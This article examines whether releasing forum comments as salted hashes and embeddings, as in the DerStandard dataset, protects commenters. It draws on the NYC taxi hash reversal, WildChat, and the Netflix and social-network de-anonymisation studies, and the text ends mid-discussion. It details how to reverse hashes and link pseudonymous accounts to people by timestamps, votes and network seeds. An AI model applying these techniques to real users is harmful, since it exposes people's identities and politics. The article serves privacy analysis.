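# Releasing user comments as salted hashes and embeddings: what re-identification research says, and whether it suffices for AI training corpora

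## What is published when comments are replaced by hashes and embeddings?

Comment sections on news sites and forums record how large numbers of people argue, agree and change their minds over many years. Social scientists study these comments, and AI developers use similar text to train and test language models. Publishing a collection of them raises a privacy problem, because people comment under their own names or aliases, often on politics, health or work, and few expect a stranger to gather ten years of their remarks into one file.

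One way to publish the collection is to replace each account name with a salted hash and each comment's text with an embedding. A one-way function computes the hash from the name joined with an extra value, the salt. A model computes the embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, from the text, and texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Researchers can still follow an account through time and compare what comments are about, but the file doesn't include the names or the text. How well this protects the commenters depends a good deal on what else the file contains.

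### The DerStandard dataset

In June 2025 Emma Fraxanet, Vicenç Gómez, Andreas Kaltenbrunner and Max Pellert presented a dataset of this kind, and revised it in 2026. It covers the discussion forums of DerStandard, a major Austrian newspaper, from 2013 to 2022, with 75.6 million comments, 412.5 million votes, nearly 248,000 users and 586,942 articles.

According to *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024), DerStandard's site has no paywall and anyone can read every comment. Readers must register to write or vote, but they may use a pseudonym. *Unpacking polarization* (2024) notes that DerStandard, unlike comparable platforms, also shows which user cast each vote on a comment and whether it was a plus or a minus. So nearly everything in the dataset was once visible to any visitor, but the dataset puts a decade of it in one place, in a form that a computer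 can search.

| On the website | In the dataset |
|---|---|
| User | Salted hash, which stays the same across all files |
| Comment number | Salted hash |
| Words of the comment | Absent, with an embedding of 896 numbers instead |
| Time of the comment | Timestamp |
| Article | Article number, timestamps and up to three topic labels |
| Replies | Full thread structure, showing which comment answers which |
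| Votes | Every individual vote, with its sign and the hashes of voter and author |
| Not shown | Activity statistics for each user, and a faction label for 14,817 of them |

The 2025 version also included each article's web address. The 2026 revision removed the addresses to make it harder to trace a row in the file to a page on the site.

The stable hash makes the dataset useful, because without it nobody could study how a user's behaviour changes or who quarrels with whom. But it also links all of an account's activity into a single long record, so anyone who can put a name to one row can put the same name to all the others. Excluding rows with a missing user, the dataset averages very roughly 280 comments and 1,500 votes per account, and active users will have far more.

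Fraxanet and colleagues computed the faction label from votes alone; no user supplied it. They took the roughly 14,800 users who had rated at least one comment in every year from 2014 to 2021, with about 76 million interactions among them, and estimated for each pair the probability that a rating between the two would be positive. Pairs with an estimate above 0.6 got a positive tie, those below 0.4 got a negative one, and those with too little evidence got none. The researchers then used a program to search for the division of users with the fewest negative ties within groups and positive ties between them. Two groups fitted best, the larger with 62% of the users, and the researchers interpreted the split as one between left and right.

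The labels are guesses at the political leaning of 14,817 accounts, made without names or text, and any one of them may be wrong. The search that produces them is approximate. On a much smaller network from Birdwatch, Twitter's fact-checking pilot, where an exact solution was feasible, the average overlap between the approximate and exact groups was 0.89. Each label is also fixed for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether someone changed camp.

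### What an embedding is

The model that turns a text into its embedding is called an encoder. To compare two embeddings, people usually compute their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0.

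Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, part of the manual for a software library that computes embeddings, compares three sentences. The two about the weather, "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!", have a similarity of 0.666, although they share no words. "He drove to the stadium" scores only 0.105 against the first and 0.141 against the second.

The biggest difference between an embedding and a hash is how each responds to small changes in the input. Hashes are designed so that changing one letter of an account name produces an unrecognizably different hash, whereas changing one word of a comment normally moves its embedding only a little. Embeddings are useful because they preserve some information about the text, and the question for privacy is how much information they preserve.

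Fraxanet's team checked that their embeddings preserve meaning. Comments that directly answer one another were the most similar, followed by comments in the same thread and then comments under the same article. Pairs from different threads or drawn at random were the least similar. Comments on a narrow topic such as football formed a clear cluster. The tests were meant to show that the data are fit for research, and they do, but they are equally good evidence that the embeddings still carry a comment's subject after its words are removed.

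The team names the exact version of the encoder that produces the 896 numbers for each comment. *KaLM-Embedding* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes the model family. Its starting point was Qwen2-0.5B, a small general-purpose language model, which the researchers trained further for embedding in many languages. The resulting model did better on a standard benchmark than others of similar size. The encoder, HIT-TMG's *KaLM-embedding-multilingual-mini-v1*, is free to download as a 1.98 GB file under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

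Naming the encoder is good scientific practice. It lets a researcher embed a new sentence, such as a statement about rent control, and search the decade's comments for those with similar embeddings. It also lets anyone test a guess at what a particular comment said. Keeping the encoder secret would make such guesses harder to test, but it would also make the embeddings much less useful to honest researchers.

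### Four things that can go wrong

Pseudonymisation and anonymisation are distinct legal terms, though people often use them interchangeably. Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers with stand-ins, but the records still concern individual people. A hospital does this when it swaps patients' names for numbers and locks the list away. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that nobody can attribute pseudonymised data to a specific person without extra information, which the holder must keep separate and secure. Anonymisation is a stricter standard, under which nobody can identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. A hospital that publishes only its yearly number of hip operations would usually meet this standard.

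The EDPB (2025), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, confirmed that pseudonymised data remain personal data if someone could attribute them to an individual with additional information. Hashing the user names is therefore a pseudonymisation step. Whether the whole release counts as anonymous depends on everything else in the file and on what information outsiders can obtain.

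Releasing comments can cause several harms, and neither term specifies which of them a release prevents. Suppose a woman in Linz writes under an alias that the hospital has postponed her hip operation for the third time, and that she will not vote for the governing party again. Someone might find out that she wrote the comment, recover its exact words or substance, or infer things about her, such as her illness, home town or politics. If she later deletes the comment, some record of it may survive that she cannot delete.

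These can happen separately. A stranger could learn from her votes which camp she belongs to without knowing her name or reading anything she wrote. A stranger could reconstruct the sentence about the operation without knowing who is waiting for it. A former colleague who already knows her alias could find her record, including ten years of her votes, without recovering any text.

The hash hides the account name and the embedding withholds the exact words, but nothing in the design is meant to prevent inferences about the writer. The faction label published for each account is one such inference, which the researchers made for good reasons.

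The author field is empty for users who closed their accounts before the data were gathered. This affects 8.46% of comments on average across the months, and 7.27% of votes lack a voter. The comments themselves stay in the dataset because they may help research on why people leave a platform. If a user closes an account today, their hash remains in the published files. The dataset also keeps 382,167 comments, 0.5% of the total, that belong to about 1,000 articles without metadata, most of which are no longer accessible on the DerStandard website. For those comments, the embedding may be the only public trace of what somebody said. This makes it harder for an outsider to check a guess against the original, but also makes a successful reconstruction more intrusive.

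### Why the team chose this design, and what they claim for it

The case for publishing at all is strong. Few large datasets of online discussion show disagreement as well as approval. Most platforms offer only likes, so researchers have to guess whether two users who never interact dislike each other or simply never met. Such data is also scarcer in German than in English. Sharing one copy also reduces the load on the newspaper's servers, because research groups don't each have to collect the same pages.

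The team could have simply published the text. One Million Posts, an earlier collection from the same forum, did this. Its description on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, lists the headline and main body of each post from June 2015 to May 2016. New numbers replace the user names, and a status field marks posts that a moderator deleted, so anyone who downloads the file can read some deleted posts. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* reports that moderators deleted 2.4% of comments in 2021, a small share but still many comments on a forum of this size.

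Fraxanet's team were careful compared with that precedent. They withheld the text to protect privacy and because deleted comments would otherwise stay readable in the research file after they had gone from the site. It is less clear how much the embedding conceals. The main body of a post in One Million Posts has at most 750 characters, fewer than the 896 numbers in the embedding. The embedding is therefore long enough to contain the text of such a post, though this doesn't establish whether anyone could recover it.

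The team make three claims about how well the data are protected. The first is that no published work has shown scalable, verbatim reconstruction of text from embeddings like theirs. This covers only the research published at the time, and an attack that recovered the gist of a comment, or the exact words of a few comments, would not contradict it. The second is that the embeddings cannot re-identify users, which leaves aside the timestamps, threads and votes. The third and broadest is that the data as a whole are anonymised. The data protection office of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose repository holds the dataset, screened and approved it, and an internal review concluded that the GDPR does not apply.

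In the revised version, the researchers warn that someone might re-identify users by manually cross-referencing the metadata with the live website, and they give this as a reason for removing the article addresses. The warning is in tension with the claim of anonymisation, because a dataset is anonymous only if such cross-referencing is not reasonably likely to work. The researchers also acknowledge that commenters may never have expected anyone to analyse their remarks on this scale, and they ask those who use the data to study aggregate patterns and not try to identify individuals. The revision cites three more papers on reconstructing text from embeddings than the first version did.

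The request not to re-identify people is also hard to enforce. The dataset has a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone copy, adapt and share it as long as they credit its creators. Nobody vets the recipients or knows who they are. This is ideal for open science, but it means that the protection of privacy has to come entirely from the data themselves. That protection has to withstand future methods as well as those of 2026, because the team can correct the copy in the repository but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

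## Can a salted hash be reversed?

Nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards, but an attacker often doesn't need one. Anyone who can list the possible inputs can hash each one and look for a match. The safety of a salted hash therefore depends mostly on how many inputs are possible and who knows the salt.

### How a hash function works

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The AEPD's *Introducción al hash como técnica de seudonimización de datos personales* (2019), a joint paper by Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), explains the steps with a toy function and the opening of *Don Quixote*:

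1. Cut the text into blocks of 20 characters. The first block is "En un lugar de la Ma".
2. Replace each letter with its place in the Spanish alphabet and each space with 0, so that E becomes 5 and N becomes 14.
3. Multiply each number by its position in the block and add up the results. The first block gives 1,331.
4. Keep only the last three digits, 331.
5. Do the same with the second block, which gives 947. Add the two and again keep the last three digits. Since 331 + 947 = 1,278, the hash so far is 278.

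The function continues this way to the end of the book. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody can recover the text from 278, because countless other texts give that number too. According to the paper, this is still a bad hash function. It has only 1,000 possible outputs, and it is easy to change a text without changing its hash.

Real hash functions mix the blocks far more thoroughly. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits (zeros and ones) whether the input is the word "Hola" or the whole novel. Finding an input that gives a chosen output should take an impractical amount of computation.

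### Why guessing works

That guarantee only helps if the input could be almost anything. Phone numbers, licence numbers and internet addresses have few enough possible values that an attacker can try them all. An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of internet address, has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible addresses. A single graphics card can make a billion guesses a second with common hash functions, so it can try every address in about four seconds. The attacker can save the results in a table and look up any hashed address at once. A stronger hash function wouldn't help, because the attacker only runs it forwards.

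In *hashing phone numbers*, Cook (2021) contrasts breaking a hash function with hashing every possible input. Google needed about a century of graphics-card time to break the older SHA-1 hash function, but anyone could easily hash all nine-digit US social security numbers and store the results in a table. Cook also mentions a study that had just hashed 118 billion phone numbers.

The AEPD's paper works through a similar case. Spanish mobile numbers all start with +346 or +347, so only 200 million are possible, far fewer than the 96 bits used to store each 12-character number would allow. The largest operator has fewer than 20 million lines. If an attacker has that operator's list of numbers, a desktop computer making a million guesses a second can hash all of them within 20 seconds. The difficulty of reversing a hash therefore depends on how uncertain the input is (its entropy), not its length.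 Any other information in the same row, such as the operator or the customer's region, shortens the list of candidates further.

### The New York taxi case

In 2014 Chris Whong, an open-data advocate, obtained 2013 trip records from New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission through a freedom of information request. The records included the time and place of each pick-up and drop-off. The commission had replaced each driver's licence number and each taxi's medallion number with its hash, using MD5, an old hash function, without a salt.

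After Whong posted the files online, someone on Reddit noticed that one driver seemed to be doing an impossible amount of business. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, recognised that driver's code as the MD5 hash of the character "0". The busy driver was a data error, but the code showed that the commission had hashed the numbers directly.

Licence numbers had six digits, or seven starting with a 5, and medallion numbers followed three fixed patterns of letters and digits. Pandurangan then calculated that there were about 3 million possible licence numbers and 19 million possible medallion numbers. (Gotham Gazette gives 2 million lic

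ence numbers and 24 million numbers in all, a difference that hardly matters to an attacker.) His computer hashed all 22 million in less than two minutes. Using about ten rented machines, he restored the numbers in all 173 million trips within an hour. Public lists connected the licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could have worked out a driver's gross income or guessed where he lived.

Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blamed the missing salt for Pandurangan's attack. A reader objected below the post that even a salt wouldn't have helped much with so few possible numbers. Who is right depends on the kind of salt. A long secret salt would have stopped the attack, but if the commission had published one salt for the whole file, the attack would have taken only two more minutes.

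If each trip had been given its own published salt, he would have had to repeat the 22 million guesses for each of 173 million trips, or 3.8 quadrillion guesses in all. At a billion guesses a second, that would take 44 days for the whole file, but only about a fiftieth of a second for any one trip. This would hinder someone who wants every driver's history, but not someone who wants to know who drove a particular passenger on a particular night.

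### Salts, keys and random numbers

The word "salt" is used for several quite different protections. Europe's data protection authorities noted in a 2014 opinion, partly reprinted in the AEPD's paper, that a salt is normally not secret. When it is secret, it functions as a key.

| Method | Can an outsider guess the input? | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash without salt | Yes, even with a table made years earlier | Nothing |
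| One public salt for all records | Yes, but only with a new table for that salt | Nothing |
| One secret salt for all records | Not while the salt is secret and hard to guess | Joining the data to another source by name |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) | Not while the key is secret and hard to guess | The same |
| Fresh public salt for each record | Yes, one record at a time | Following an account from one record to the next |
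| Fresh secret salt for each record, later deleted | No | The same, and nobody can check a hash again |
| Random number for each account, with no stored table | No | Adding new data under the old pseudonyms |

The arrangement in the third row makes some research harder. Suppose a team surveys DerStandard readers and gets their consent to combine their answers with their voting records. Without the salt, the team can't find those readers in the dataset by hashing their account details, so it has to ask whoever holds the salt.

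HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with an input. It hashes the key together with the input, then hashes the result together with the key again. The second round prevents an attack on MD5 and SHA-256 in which somebody who sees the hash of a secret followed by a message can compute the hash of certain longer messages without knowing the secret. This protection matters a lot for verifying messages, but much less for hiding a fixed list of account numbers. HMAC is still the better default, but it makes little difference to guessing attacks because a weak key is as easy to guess as a weak salt.

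The simplest option is to replace each identifier with a random number. Drogkaris (2021), in *On overview of existing pseudonymisation techniques*, gives the example of a table in which Mary Adams becomes 1 and John Brown becomes 2. The table must be kept secret because it links the numbers to the names. If the data holder draws the numbers at random and destroys the table, an attacker has no formula for testing guesses. Pandurangan recommended random numbers for the taxi data, as an alternative to encrypting each value with a secret key.

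### DerStandard's salt

Fraxanet and colleagues joined each user or comment identifier from the website with a single secret salt, then hashed the result with BLAKE2s, a fast, modern function, to produce an 8-byte (64-bit) output. They did not hash the article numbers, which can still be used to find the articles on the newspaper's site. Joining the salt to the identifier without HMAC is not a serious flaw, because BLAKE2s is not vulnerable to the length-extension attacks that HMAC prevents.

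Eight bytes is short for a hash, and two different comments could by chance get the same one. With n comments and 2⁶⁴ possible hashes, the probability that this happens anywhere in the dataset is roughly

n² / (2 × 2⁶⁴)

The probability that at least two of the 75.6 million comments share a hash is about 1.5 in 10,000. For the nearly 248,000 users, it is less than 2 in a billion, so researchers can safely assume that each user hash belongs to one account.

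The short output doesn't make guessing much easier or harder. There are so few possible identifiers that unsalted hashes would be very easy to reverse. Even if comment numbers had ten digits, a computer could try them all in ten seconds. The hashes are irreversible, as the team describe them, only as long as nobody else can find the salt.

An attacker who knows one identifier and its hash could try one salt after another until the identifier produced that hash. A commenter might have such a pair, because she can see her own comment on the website and, if she remembers when she posted, might recognise her row in the file.

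How long this takes depends on the salt:

- A 32-bit salt has 4.3 billion possible values, and at a billion guesses a second she would find it in about four seconds.
- A random 64-bit salt would take up to 585 years on one such machine, or about seven months on a thousand of them.
- A random 128-bit salt would take around 10²² years, and no realistic number of machines would help.

These figures apply only if a computer chose the salt at random. If a person made it up, for instance from the project's name and a year, an attacker might guess it quickly by trying a list of likely phrases, even if it is long. Fraxanet and colleagues do not report how long their salt is or how they generated it. Reporting both would not weaken a good salt, and it would settle whether theirs can be guessed.

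### If the salt leaks, or the team reuses or deletes it

If the salt leaked, anyone who had it could hash the identifiers visible on the website and match them to the file, linking every account's rows to an alias and to comments that are still online. The team could choose a new salt for the next version, but this would not protect copies that people have already downloaded. The salt therefore has to stay secret for as long as anyone in the dataset could be harmed, which might be decades after the research group has moved on.

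Reusing the salt for a later release would let researchers follow accounts from 2022 into newer data, and it would also weaken protection for people who leave. If a user closed her account and the team collected the pages again, her name would be missing from the new file, but her comments would have the same hashes as before. Anyone with the old file could then fill in the author. A new salt wouldn't solve this, because her comments would still have the same timestamps and, if the team kept the same encoder, practically the same embeddings.

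Deleting the salt would be the safest choice against leaks, theft and court orders. But the team could then no longer extend the dataset under the same pseudonyms, or easily find the record of a user who asks them to remove it. The paper describes the salt as undisclosed, so it may still exist.

The AEPD's paper argues that when all records share a salt, deleting the salt doesn't erase the information, because with enough known pairs of inputs and hashes, only one salt would fit them all. This is correct in information theory, but an attacker would still have to find the salt, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a random 128-bit one. The argument is more worrying over long periods, because someone may discover a weakness in the hash function. The paper notes that personal data can matter for as long as the person lives, and that a system that could reasonably be expected to hold for more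 than seventy years would be exceptionally robust.

The authorities are more willing to speak of anonymisation when each record has a fresh salt. They accept that the hashed identifier could count as anonymous if the data holder deletes both the original and its salt and has further safeguards in place. One of these is that the hash must have no link to identifying or indirectly identifying information, in the same record or in parallel tables. They also recommend properly random salts, secure access to the hashing process and regular audits. EDPS's *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019), the official English summary, warns that hashing sometimes carries a high risk of identifying the original input. The US Federal Trade Commission has similarly told companies that hashing does not make data anonymous.

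DerStandard's design doesn't meet this standard. It uses one salt for everything, and each user's hash comes with timestamps, votes and replies. Using one salt is defensible, because with a fresh salt for every comment the hashes would no longer show which of the 75.6 million comments came from the same user. Calling the result anonymous because of the hashing is much harder to defend.

### WildChat's hashed addresses

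People who release datasets of conversations with AI systems face the same choice. WildChat's creators gave free access to OpenAI's GPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes the public dataset as containing the full text of each conversation, a hash of the user's IP address, and the user's country and state.

Hashing alone can't ensure that a dataset retains no personally identifiable information, though *PromptPrint* (2026), a study that uses WildChat, states that it does. Hashing did not protect the licence numbers released by New York's taxi commission, and a computer can try every IPv4 address in seconds. WildChat's hashed addresses are easy to recover unless its creators added a long secret salt or key. A recovered address would not name anyone by itself, but it could point to a household or an office, and the internet provider may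 know who was using it.

Even if the addresses cannot be recovered, the hashes still show which conversations came from the same address. *PromptPrint* tests whether people can be recognised by the way they write prompts, and it uses the hashes to group prompts by user, with 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users. *WildVis* (2024) presents a public search tool in which clicking on a hashed address brings up the other conversations from that address. This helps researchers who study how people use chatbots, but it is equally useful to someone who recognises a neighbour in one conversation and wants to read the others.

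An IP address, however, does not reliably identify one person, because several people may share an address and many providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 3,099 hashes that probably came from shared networks, along with 677,000 conversations. This left 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million hashes, or about 1.4 per hash. For most users, the hash therefore links few conversations, though this is largely accidental.

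### The same person keeps the same hash

DerStandard's trails are much longer, because people keep their accounts. About 44% of users in the dataset were active for at least a year, and roughly 1,100 for the whole decade. Each user keeps the same hash throughout. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices*, a 2019 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls this deterministic pseudonymisation, as opposed to fully randomised pseudonymisation, where the same person gets a new pseudonym every time.

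As a middle option, the team could have given each user a new pseudonym every year, so that identifying one comment would expose at most a year of activity. Researchers could still study who argues with whom in a given year, but not how anyone's views change over ten years. This would protect users only if nobody could link a user's pseudonyms through habits that stay the same, such as when she posts and whom she votes for.

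If all of a user's comments carry the same hash, anyone who identifies one comment can find the rest. For example, if a woman shows a colleague her comment about a hip operation and he finds its row in the dataset, he can search for that row's hash to find her other comments. A longer salt wouldn't protect her, and neither would replacing the hash with a random number that stays the same across her comments, because he doesn't need to reverse anything.

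## What can link a hashed account back to a person?

The colleague can find the woman's row because the newspaper's website and the dataset both show which article she commented on, when she posted, which comment she was answering and what votes hers received. Hashing changes none of these details. A linkage attack matches records in one source with records in another that names people, using whatever fields the two share.

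DerStandard users often post under an alias, so a stranger has to find out both which alias is behind the hash and who is behind the alias. The hash protects only the alias. How well the alias protects the person varies, since some people post under their real names, some have told friends or colleagues their alias, and some use the same alias on many sites.

### Article and time

Removing the article addresses in 2026 does little to hinder an attacker, because the file still contains the article number, and Fraxanet and colleagues explain how to form an address from it. The attacker still has to tell the comments under an article apart, and the easiest way is by time.

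The dataset averages 129 comments per article. If n comments arrive independently and evenly over k minutes, the chance that a particular comment has its minute to itself is

(1 − 1/k)^(n − 1)

For 129 comments over a day (1,440 minutes), this gives 91%. If they all arrive within two hours, it gives 34%.

This is a rough estimate, not a measurement. Real discussions start fast and tail off, and articles differ enormously. OFAI's *One Million Posts*, the download page for the older corpus from the same forum, gives a median of 22 posts per article and a maximum of 3,656. The same formula gives very different answers for quiet and busy articles:

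| Comments under the article | Arriving over | Alone in their minute | Alone in their second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | One day | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 22 | Two hours | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 129 | One day | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 129 | Two hours | 34% | 98% |
| 3,656 | One day | 8% | 96% |
| 3,656 | Two hours | Nearly 0% | 60% |

Busy articles hold a disproportionate share of all comments, so a typical comment appears among more comments than a typical article receives. But the precision of the timestamps matters even more. Fraxanet and colleagues do not state how precise the published times are. In the older corpus, the sample rows in Hugging Face's *One Million Posts* show times to the millisecond. If the times in the DerStandard files are precise to at least the second, time and article together single out most comments in every row of the table.

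Comments posted in the same minute usually differ in other ways. About 71% of comments are replies, and the dataset gives each reply's parent and depth in the thread. It also gives the plus and minus votes, though these may have changed on the website since the team collected them.

The colleague can narrow the remaining candidates because the hash is the same on all of a person's comments. Suppose the colleague knows roughly when the woman posted two comments, and 30 other people commented on the same article in the same minute each time. Schabus, Skowron and Trapp (2017), in *One Million Posts*, counted more than 52,000 people who wrote on the forum in 2015. If people commented at random, the expected number of others who commented in both minutes would be 30 × 30 / 52,000, or about 0.02. Regulars tend to follow the same topics, so the true number is higher, but a third comment would usually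 single out her account.

### The match with One Million Posts

Fraxanet's team have already linked their dataset to another, One Million Posts, by comparing exact timestamps. In One Million Posts, the newspaper's moderators had labelled 11,773 comments by hand as off-topic, discriminating and so on. The team found 1,415 of these comments, or 12%, in their own dataset.

Their purpose was harmless, but the older corpus contains the comments' text, so anyone who repeats the match can put the original words of those 1,415 comments beside the hash and the embedding. The older corpus has numbers in place of user names, so a match doesn't directly reveal an alias, but if a comment is still online, the website shows the same words next to the writer's alias. Each match also links a user number in the old corpus to a hash in the new one, which ties the user's other posts in the old corpus to the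 same hash. The median user has five posts there, but one has 4,682.

It is unclear why the match found so few comments. The team suggest that the missing ones fall outside the decade they covered, or that users or moderators had removed them. The first explanation can't account for many, because OFAI dates the corpus from June 2015 to May 2016, well inside that decade. Moderators took down 62,320 posts in the whole corpus, about 6%. Removals should be more common among the labelled comments, since Schabus and colleagues chose some of them from articles where moderators had blocked many posts, but probably not common enough to explain the 88% that are missing. Perhaps the two collections recorded some times differently.

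The 12% match rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much a determined attacker could match. It also covers only the labelled comments, and the corpus has a million others. If those matched at the same rate, matching would recover the text of about 120,000 more comments.

### A handful of votes

Rounding the timestamps would make this kind of matching harder, but the release would still include each account's voting record, which averages about 1,500 votes. The best-known evidence on records like these comes from film ratings.

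In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. It published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. It removed the subscribers' names but kept the films, the ratings from one to five and the dates. Netflix assured subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own ratings, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

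Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their method starts with a few things an attacker might know about a subscriber and scores every record in the file:

1. For each film the attacker knows about, compare his version of the rating and date with the record's. A near miss still earns points, so he can be off by a star or by two weeks.
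2. Multiply the points by 1/log(s), where s is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 raters then counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. Add up the points for the record.
4. Accept the best record only if its lead over the second best is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Otherwise, report no match.

The last step guards against naming the wrong person when the target isn't in the file. This mattered because the file included only about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers. To test this step, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and with high probability the method reported no match.

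An attacker who had eight of a subscriber's film ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates to within 14 days could uniquely identify 99% of records. Two ratings with dates to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight identified 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated.

These percentages measure how distinctive the records are, not how many people an attacker could name. The researchers simulated the attacker's knowledge by sampling from the records themselves. For a more realistic test, they searched the Netflix file for the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb. Two users matched, with leads of about 28 and 15 standard deviations, while nearly all the others had leads of 2 or less. Nobody could confirm the matches independently, but leads that large are very hard to explain by chance. One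 match rested mainly on the ratings and the other mainly on the dates.

The method works because people's tastes rarely coincide. Most subscribers had no near twin anywhere in the file, even when the researchers compared only which films people had rated. A simplified version of their mathematics shows how quickly the candidates run out. If there are N people in the file and any stranger shares at most a fraction p of the target's entries, then after m randomly chosen entries the expected number of strangers who fit all of them is at most

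N × p^m

DerStandard has about 248,000 users. If no stranger shares more than a tenth of a user's votes, eight known votes leave an expected 0.002 false matches. If the closest strangers share three tenths, it takes about 15 votes to get below 0.01. The size of the forum hardly matters, because at an overlap of one tenth, a forum ten times as large would require only one more vote.

Nobody has measured p for DerStandard, and heavy users who follow the same debates may overlap a good deal. But a single vote there is much more distinctive than a film rating. In a file like Netflix's, hundreds of people share almost any rating, whereas the average DerStandard comment has between five and six votes. The website also shows who cast them, so an observer doesn't have to guess at anyone's tastes.

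The dataset's user file contains another kind of identifying information. For each hash, it lists the number of comments written, the votes given and received, and the times of the first and last activity. In the Netflix study, knowing a similar total, the number of films someone had rated, sometimes more than doubled the chance of a complete identification, even with an error of 50%.

### Who votes on whom

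Even if the team removed the times, article numbers and totals, and published only which hashed accounts had voted on which others, the votes would still form a network whose shape can identify the people in it.

In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) showed that the connections between accounts can be used to identify them. They collected the "follow" links among 224,000 Twitter accounts and the contacts among 3.3 million accounts on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They then treated the Twitter network as anonymous and tried to identify its accounts using only the Flickr network.

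The attack begins with a few accounts that the attacker has already matched, called seeds. Suppose he knows which Twitter accounts belong to Anna, Ben and Clara. On Flickr, all three are in contact with Dora. If exactly one unmatched Twitter account has links to all three, it is probably Dora's, and the attacker can then use it to help identify her contacts. The program repeats this across the network. It gives less weight to accounts with very many links, since these would fit almost anybody, and accepts a match only if it is clearly better than the alternatives and also holds when the program searches in the other direction. It also revises early matches, which are more often wrong, as it matches more accounts.

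To check the results, the researchers compared user names, real names and locations and found around 27,000 pairs of accounts that belonged to the same people. This also shows how many people used the same name across sites. Starting from 150 seeds, the program matched 30.8% of these users correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left 57% unmatched. The researchers gave users with more links more weight in these percentages.

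The 12% error rate in the paper's summary is a share of all the users tested. Of the matches the program made, about 28% were wrong, so its precision was 72% and its recall 31%. That is too unreliable for accusing anyone, but good enough for a list of suspects. The wrong matches were often close, with 41% leading to a direct neighbour of the right account and 55% to someone who gave the same location.

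The process needs a threshold number of seeds to spread through a network. In a separate experiment, on overlapping samples of more than 100,000 users from one network, it usually stopped after at most a few dozen correct matches when there were too few seeds. It began to spread somewhere between 15 and 45 seeds. The researchers warn that these numbers depend heavily on the network, but an attacker can keep collecting seeds until he has enough.

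DerStandard would probably be an easier target than Twitter was. Fewer than 15% of the users' relationships in that experiment appeared on both sites, whereas DerStandard's dataset and website show the same votes by the same people, except where users have since deleted or changed them. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) describes a closer parallel, a contest held that year on the data science site Kaggle. The organisers published part of Flickr's network without names and asked entrants to predict which links were real. The winners collected Flickr's network themselves and matched it to the contest's copy, again using seeds. The two copies differed only because the site had changed in the meantime.

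Seeds would be easy to find on DerStandard, since any user who recognises her own row is one. Later attacks need no seeds. *Privacy in Social Media* (2018) surveys several, and *Quantification of De-anonymization Risks in Social Networks* (2017) mentions one from 2014. These attacks are unnecessary for the current dataset, because matching on article and time is simpler. They matter for judging repairs, since blurring the times would not make the votes anonymous.

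### What an attacker gains if the comments were public anyway

Linking an account's public comments and votes to one hash can expose far more than those comments and votes do separately.

AOL's search logs are the classic example. In August 2006, AOL published searches by about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at The New York Times identified one woman by following her number through searches about a small town in Georgia and people with a particular surname. No single search identified her, but the number linked all her searches, including those about health and private life. DerStandard's dataset doesn't contain the words of the comments, so nobody can simply read it like this, but its hashes also link each account's comments and votes.

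The file also contains information that was never on the website, such as the faction labels an algorithm assigned to 14,817 users. If the woman in Linz is one of those users, her colleague learns which political camp the algorithm put her in, and she may not know that the label exists.

Users who only vote have the least reason to expect to be identified. About 52% of accounts voted more than ten times, and about 36% commented more than ten times, so at least 16% of accounts, or about 40,000 people, voted regularly but wrote little or nothing. Withholding the comment text gives them almost no protection, because their votes are the sensitive part and the dataset contains all of them.

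Someone who links a hash to an alias today can also keep that link after the user has deleted her comments and closed her account. Narayanan and Shmatikov similarly warn in their Netflix study that once a subscriber's whole history has been linked to her name, anyone with the file can recognise her under a new alias if she mentions a few of the films she rated. A DerStandard user who wanted to start again unrecognised would have to avoid repeating ten years of recognisable opinions and habits.

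Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that a release of film ratings should be judged by whether it could harm any subscriber, not by whether the average subscriber minds. From the Netflix record of one IMDb user, they could guess at his politics and religious views, none of which he had revealed in his public ratings. The same test applies to votes on a newspaper forum, even though most people's votes would interest nobody.

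### Do effort and terms of use deter people?

The work needed to link an account to a person may offer some protection. Fraxanet and colleagues describe the risk as manual cross-referencing, and they ask users of the data not to attempt it. Most people who download the 75 million embeddings are researchers with no interest in identifying commenters, and a request from fellow researchers probably restrains them.

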